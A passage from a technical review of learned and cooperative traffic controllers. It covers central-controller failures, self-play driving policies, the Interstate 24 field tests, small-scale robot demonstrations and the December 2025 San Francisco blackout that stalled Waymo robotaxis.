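Suppose the stopped car ahead of B in the three-car attention example does not exist and someone has inserted its entry. In the full-state version, A probably slows down unnecessarily, and every other active vehicle on the map receives the same false entry. In the local version, A ignores anything beyond 100 metres, and a car that relies on radar alone would not receive the false entry.

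Guidance can also cause harm unintentionally, as it did in *DH-VLM*, where the roadside advice was based on an incomplete view. A vehicle could use its own sensors to check messages about objects within their range, but it needs the messages for objects beyond that range.

### When the central computer stops

A roadside computer can command every vehicle only while the computer, its sensors and its radio link are all working. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three work together 99.7% of the time, which leaves about 26 hours a year without this control.

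A brief control failure at a bottleneck can have a lasting effect, because a jam persists after its cause has gone. If control fails for a minute in heavy traffic and a jam forms, outflow falls from about 2,030 vehicles an hour to 1,550. If the jam lasts through a two-hour peak, almost 1,000 fewer vehicles get through. The restored controller might clear the jam sooner by holding back many vehicles at once, which is easier for a central computer than for separate cars. Nobody seems to have measured this recovery with a learned controller.

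The damage from losing commands also depends on what the vehicles can do without them. A vehicle that plans its own motion, as in the design by Klimke and colleagues, can keep following its plan, but one that receives an acceleration every second has nothing to follow once the commands stop.

Falling back on a local controller with a 100-metre view would barely reduce throughput on the narrowing road. At the three-way junction, however, virtual signals did much better than any vehicle controller, and a fallback would lose that advantage.

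A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. For example, the two vehicles at the entrance to the bottleneck earn the full reward of 2 only if exactly one goes. A central computer picks one of them at random, and vehicles without a connection follow the rule that the left lane goes first. They earn 2 if both are connected or both are disconnected. If only the left vehicle loses its connection, it always goes, so half the time both go and the average reward is 1.5. If only the right one does, it always waits, so half the time neither goes and the average is 1. The central computer can avoid this by using the same left-first rule, or by giving no more orders as soon as one vehicle loses its connection.

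Local control limits most failures to one vehicle and the drivers behind it, or about ten vehicles in all at a penetration rate of 10%. But if all the vehicles share parameters, and so run the same network, a situation that the network handles badly can make them all fail in the same way, and a faulty software update can reach them all at once.

### Local driving at very large scale

The strongest evidence that vehicles can drive reliably without a central computer or messages comes from self-play, in which copies of one policy learn by driving among one another. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in less than ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors.

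Each simulated world contains up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all running the same network of six million parameters. Each agent observes the map and the positions, speeds and sizes of at most the 20 nearest others within 200 metres, but not their destinations or accelerations. Each is rewarded individually for reaching a goal without crashing or breaking rules.

The researchers vary the weights in this reward between drivers and hide each driver's weights from the others. Some drivers are cautious and others run red lights, so the policy has to cope with behaviour it cannot predict. This is the same approach as randomising penetration rates, but it varies the drivers' behaviour instead.

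In a long simulation with all drivers set to prioritise safety, vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because every simulated driver ran the same policy and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training.

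Tests among other kinds of drivers are more relevant to robustness. Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, including two built from recorded real traffic. In one of these it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and its fault.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy at a bottleneck, where an obstruction closed all but one lane of a motorway. After a billion training steps, counting each vehicle's decisions separately, only the vehicles on the right got through. After ten billion, those in the left lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion every vehicle succeeded in all 100 runs. Learning to merge three flows into one at a road closure took about a trillion steps. COIN trained for about a million steps with up to 40 vehicles, or up to about 40 million decisions.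 Small experiments may therefore underestimate what local controllers can learn. They may also underestimate full-state controllers, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not train for comparison.

The bottleneck test measures whether vehicles get past the bottleneck, not how many do so per hour. It includes no human drivers whose late reactions cause a capacity drop, and no vehicle receives a reward for holding back to help the others. A policy can be very safe under these conditions without raising throughput in mixed traffic.

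People may also find it hard to share the road with such a policy. *SPACeR* (2025) lists divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that maximises reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. One remedy is to add a little human driving data to the training. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, adding 30 minutes of it to training on 100 maps cut at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% of runs. Three hours of data helped less, with a rate of 21.8%. Greater variety in training helped more, with a rate of 3.8% after training on 50,000 maps without any human data. The surrounding cars followed a standard car-following rule, so the test cannot show whether real drivers would understand what the car was about to do.

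## Evidence from real roads

Researchers have tested a few learned traffic controllers on public roads, always with a person at the wheel. In August 2021, four cars with a learned cruise controller drove in morning traffic on Interstate 24, south-east of Nashville, Tennessee. *From sim-to-real* (Vinitsky, 2022), a dissertation that also contains the Bay Bridge work, describes the test.

### A learned cruise controller on Interstate 24

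The controller was meant to smooth stop-and-go waves, which waste fuel because drivers keep braking and speeding up. Each car observed its own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. It chose an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared and could not change lanes. Vinitsky notes that radar alone probably cannot reveal slow waves spread over a long stretch of road, so smoothing those would require roadside detectors or cameras.

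The team drove an instrumented car along a 14.5-kilometre stretch of the motorway and used 60 of its westbound trips, 772 kilometres in all, for training. They simulated only a controlled car and five human drivers following a car that replayed one of these trips, not the whole motorway. The controller therefore trained on real traffic waves, although the simulated drivers behind it still followed a formula.

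Its reward at each tenth of a second was

r = 1 − E − 0.002a² − 2P,

where E is the fuel used, a is the acceleration, and P is 1 if the gap is under 7 metres, over 120 metres or under one second, and 0 otherwise. Without P, the car would save the most fuel by stopping. With it, a single step at a bad gap costs more than a good step can earn. During training the critic also received the distance covered, the fuel used so far and the time, which the car does not need on the road.

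In simulation, fuel economy improved by 16% for the controlled car and by 10% on average across the platoon. Those figures come from the same trips the controller trained on. Vinitsky had too little data to hold any back, and used the road test to check whether the controller generalised.

The network needed several handwritten corrections before it could drive on the motorway. When the radar finds no vehicle ahead, it reports a gap of 250 metres, and the network had learned to stay within 120. At high speed and gaps above 150 metres, it slowly braked. The team therefore blended its output with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared, giving the fixed value the weight

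w = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1(h − 120))),

where h is the gap in metres. The weight is 12% at 100 metres, 50% at 120 and 95% at 150. Other rules capped the speed and braked if the car was closing on its leader too fast, and a separate safety controller could override the result.

The team tested the controller in stages. The car first followed a simulated vehicle. Next, a passenger read the controller's target speeds aloud to a human driver, who followed them. The controller then drove the car on a quiet road, and finally on Interstate 24.

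The test platoon had eleven cars. Two human-driven cars led, followed by four controlled cars alternating with four human-driven cars, and one more human-driven car came last. The two leading cars provided a baseline for fuel use in unsmoothed traffic, since nothing behind could affect them. The learned controller ran three times, all on the morning of 6 August. Other vehicles kept cutting into the platoon, but their number is unknown because each car sensed only the one in front.

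All three runs were safe, and the car Vinitsky examined in detail kept a gap of about three seconds, close to what the simulation predicted. The evidence on fuel is much weaker, because the team estimated the saving in simulation and did not measure it on the road. Vinitsky replayed the lead cars' recorded movements in the simulator, once with the learned controller following and once with a simulated human driver. The controlled car's fuel economy was 8% better than the simulated human's, and the cars behind it improved slightly. Congestion was light that morning, and Vinitsky writes that conclusive results would need more test days.

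The replay also assumes that other drivers would have cut in at the same moments and with similar gaps, whoever was driving. At 20 metres per second, a three-second gap is 60 metres long, which probably leads more drivers to move in than a shorter gap would. In the simulated Bay Bridge tests, lane changes by human drivers removed much of the benefit at low penetration rates.

### About 100 cars in November 2022

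The next test on this motorway, Interstate 24, was much larger. In the week of 14 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium ran about 100 cars during the morning rush hour for five days, as *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes. The cars had level 2 automation, which controls speed and steering while a human driver supervises. The team tried several controllers, some derived from mathematical models and others developed with AI. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

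The 2021 team had data only from its own cars. By 2022, Tennessee had built I-24 MOTION, a 4.2-mile stretch of the motorway with 276 cameras on poles 110 feet high. Each pole has six cameras covering about 500 feet of road, and software turns the video into a track for every vehicle, more than 150,000 a day. Researchers can therefore measure what happens to human drivers around a controlled car.

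Even 100 cars are a small share of the traffic on such a road. If each of the four lanes carried 1,500 vehicles an hour and every controlled car passed a given point once an hour, fewer than 2% of vehicles would be controlled. With 20 metres of lane per vehicle, controlled cars in the same lane would be about 1.2 kilometres apart, far beyond the range of their radar. They could not coordinate by sensing one another, so they would need a radio link or a roadside system.

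A single car can still affect the traffic behind it. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from that week in which one automated car drove differently from the rest in one of the four lanes. The cameras showed smaller swings in speed over time and smaller speed differences between vehicles. The car used an explicit feedback rule, not a learned network, so the result supports local control of stop-and-go waves but does not show whether learning improves it.

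It is harder to tell how much of any improvement came from the controlled cars, because waves also fade on their own and traffic varies from day to day. The cameras let researchers compare the traffic just ahead of a controlled car with the traffic just behind it, which uses the same road within a minute or two. This removes most of the variation between days, but a few such comparisons cannot give a reliable average effect.

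Comparing whole mornings would take far more data. Suppose that fuel use per kilometre varies between ordinary mornings with a standard deviation of 10%, and that researchers compare five test mornings with 40 ordinary ones. The standard error of the difference is 10% × √(1/5 + 1/40), or 4.7%, so a saving of 8% would be within two standard errors of zero. If each controller ran on only one morning, the standard error would be about 10%.

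The cameras have since collected records long enough for such a baseline. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday mornings from May to July 2024, excluding light-traffic holidays and days with major disruptions. It reconstructs more than 500,000 trips through stop-and-go traffic from the average speeds on each short piece of road. The study estimates how much smoothing could reduce emissions and does not test a controller, but records like these would also show how much traffic varies between ordinary mornings.

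Several cooperating learned agents have also set variable speed-limit signs on Interstate 24. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses the same cameras to judge how well the signs warn drivers. Signs reach every driver whatever the penetration rate of automated vehicles, but drivers can ignore them more easily than a slow car ahead.

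All the car tests on Interstate 24 were about smoothing traffic waves. They do not show whether learned controllers can make real drivers take turns at a bottleneck, where simulated vehicles gained most from seeing farther or knowing how many vehicles were already inside.

### Model roads and small robots

Researchers have physically tested merging and crossing only at small scale. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* describes one such test on a scaled-down roundabout, where researchers ran simulation-trained policies without further training. A policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without noise. A later study found that training against an adversary that deliberately chooses the disturbances worked better than training with random noise. Both results are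 consistent with the simulated tests of delayed messages, in which vehicles handled faults better when they had encountered them in training.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated COIN, in which vehicles use one another's data only during training, with eight wheeled robots at a model junction without signals. Each robot measured 20 by 23 centimetres. Other vehicles existed only in software, and the controller could not distinguish them from the real ones. The robots reached their destinations without colliding, but Zhang and colleagues report no measurements from the demonstration.

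The robots followed waypoints that a program derived from paths the trained model generated in a simulation, while infrared cameras around the room tracked each robot's position. No robot had to detect another with its own sensors, so the demonstration cannot show how COIN would handle a hidden or misjudged vehicle.

The robots' wheels also let them move in any direction, which a car cannot do. In simulation, COIN's policy sometimes moves abruptly or strays from its lane, and having the robots follow prepared waypoints could hide these faults. The demonstration does show that real machines can follow the paths closely enough to avoid one another. Zhang and colleagues say the next step is to test with the policy running on board.

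Smith and colleagues' one-tenth-scale cars provided a stronger test of local driving because they could drive using their own sensors, with the radio link switched off.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

Commercial driverless taxis have driven far more on real roads than the vehicles in any of these experiments, but they do not run the cooperative controllers described here. Each taxi drives to its own destination, and no shared reward trains the taxis to improve traffic flow. The taxis' failures still show what happens when many cars with the same software depend on one central service.

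The best-documented case is the blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the city's largest driverless fleet, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for a reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of these requests created a backlog.

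According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car, and in over 96% of cases the car then drove on by itself. Some of these stops were caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals does fit Waymo's figures, since 4% of 1,593 is about 64.

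SFCTA reports that at least three stopped Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. The hotline, like the confirmation service, was a central resource that many people needed at the same time.

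The cars' software did not appear to have failed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure". Mobile networks also went down during the blackout (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), but in its filing Waymo blamed the volume of requests and did not mention lost connections.

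A remote-assistance service that copes easily when cars need help at different times can still fail when one event makes them all request it at once. Suppose ten people each answer two requests a minute, or 20 a minute in total. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, so the real figures may be quite different.

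Simulated link failures usually drop messages or delay them by a fraction of a second. In San Francisco the link apparently kept working but replies took minutes, and the cars had no rule for going ahead without a reply. A controller that relies on a roadside computer could fail in the same way if the computer slowed down in heavy traffic, when coordination is most needed.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more shared information so that they need less central help. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, and that its director of product management said cars there need not contact remote staff at dark signals. The 829 cars crossed about eight dark signals each, so one message to a car might replace several requests from it. A similarly small broadcast, the average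 speed, helped local controllers at the simulated motorway merge. With Waymo's message, a car can distinguish a broken light from a citywide failure, which it cannot do from one dark junction alone. However, if Waymo marked a region by mistake, every car in it would receive the error.

### Robotaxis that blocked one another

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the blackout and says he has experienced this himself. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, which he thinks is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

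If car B is behind car A at a dark junction and asks for help first, staff who answer requests in order of arrival will give B permission to move while A still blocks it. Someone who could see both positions would answer A first. Staff need only the cars' positions and a rule for sorting requests to do this, not central control of the cars' steering. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate.

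Smith also argues that a car may belong in level 3 of the industry's classification if it simply pauses in a live lane while it waits, in a way a human driver would not. A level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Stopping is a reasonable local response when one car cannot work out how to proceed, but it can close a junction when hundreds of cars follow the same rule.

The other large stoppage of this period is less useful as evidence because nobody has officially explained it. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, and the police gave the cause only as a "system failure". Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

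凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, reports that Chinese regulators have drafted a mandatory standard requiring a driverless car to choose a reasonable action on its own when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Under that standard, the cars in San Francisco would have had to treat the junction with its traffic lights out as a four-way stop and cross without waiting for a reply, or pull out of the lane.
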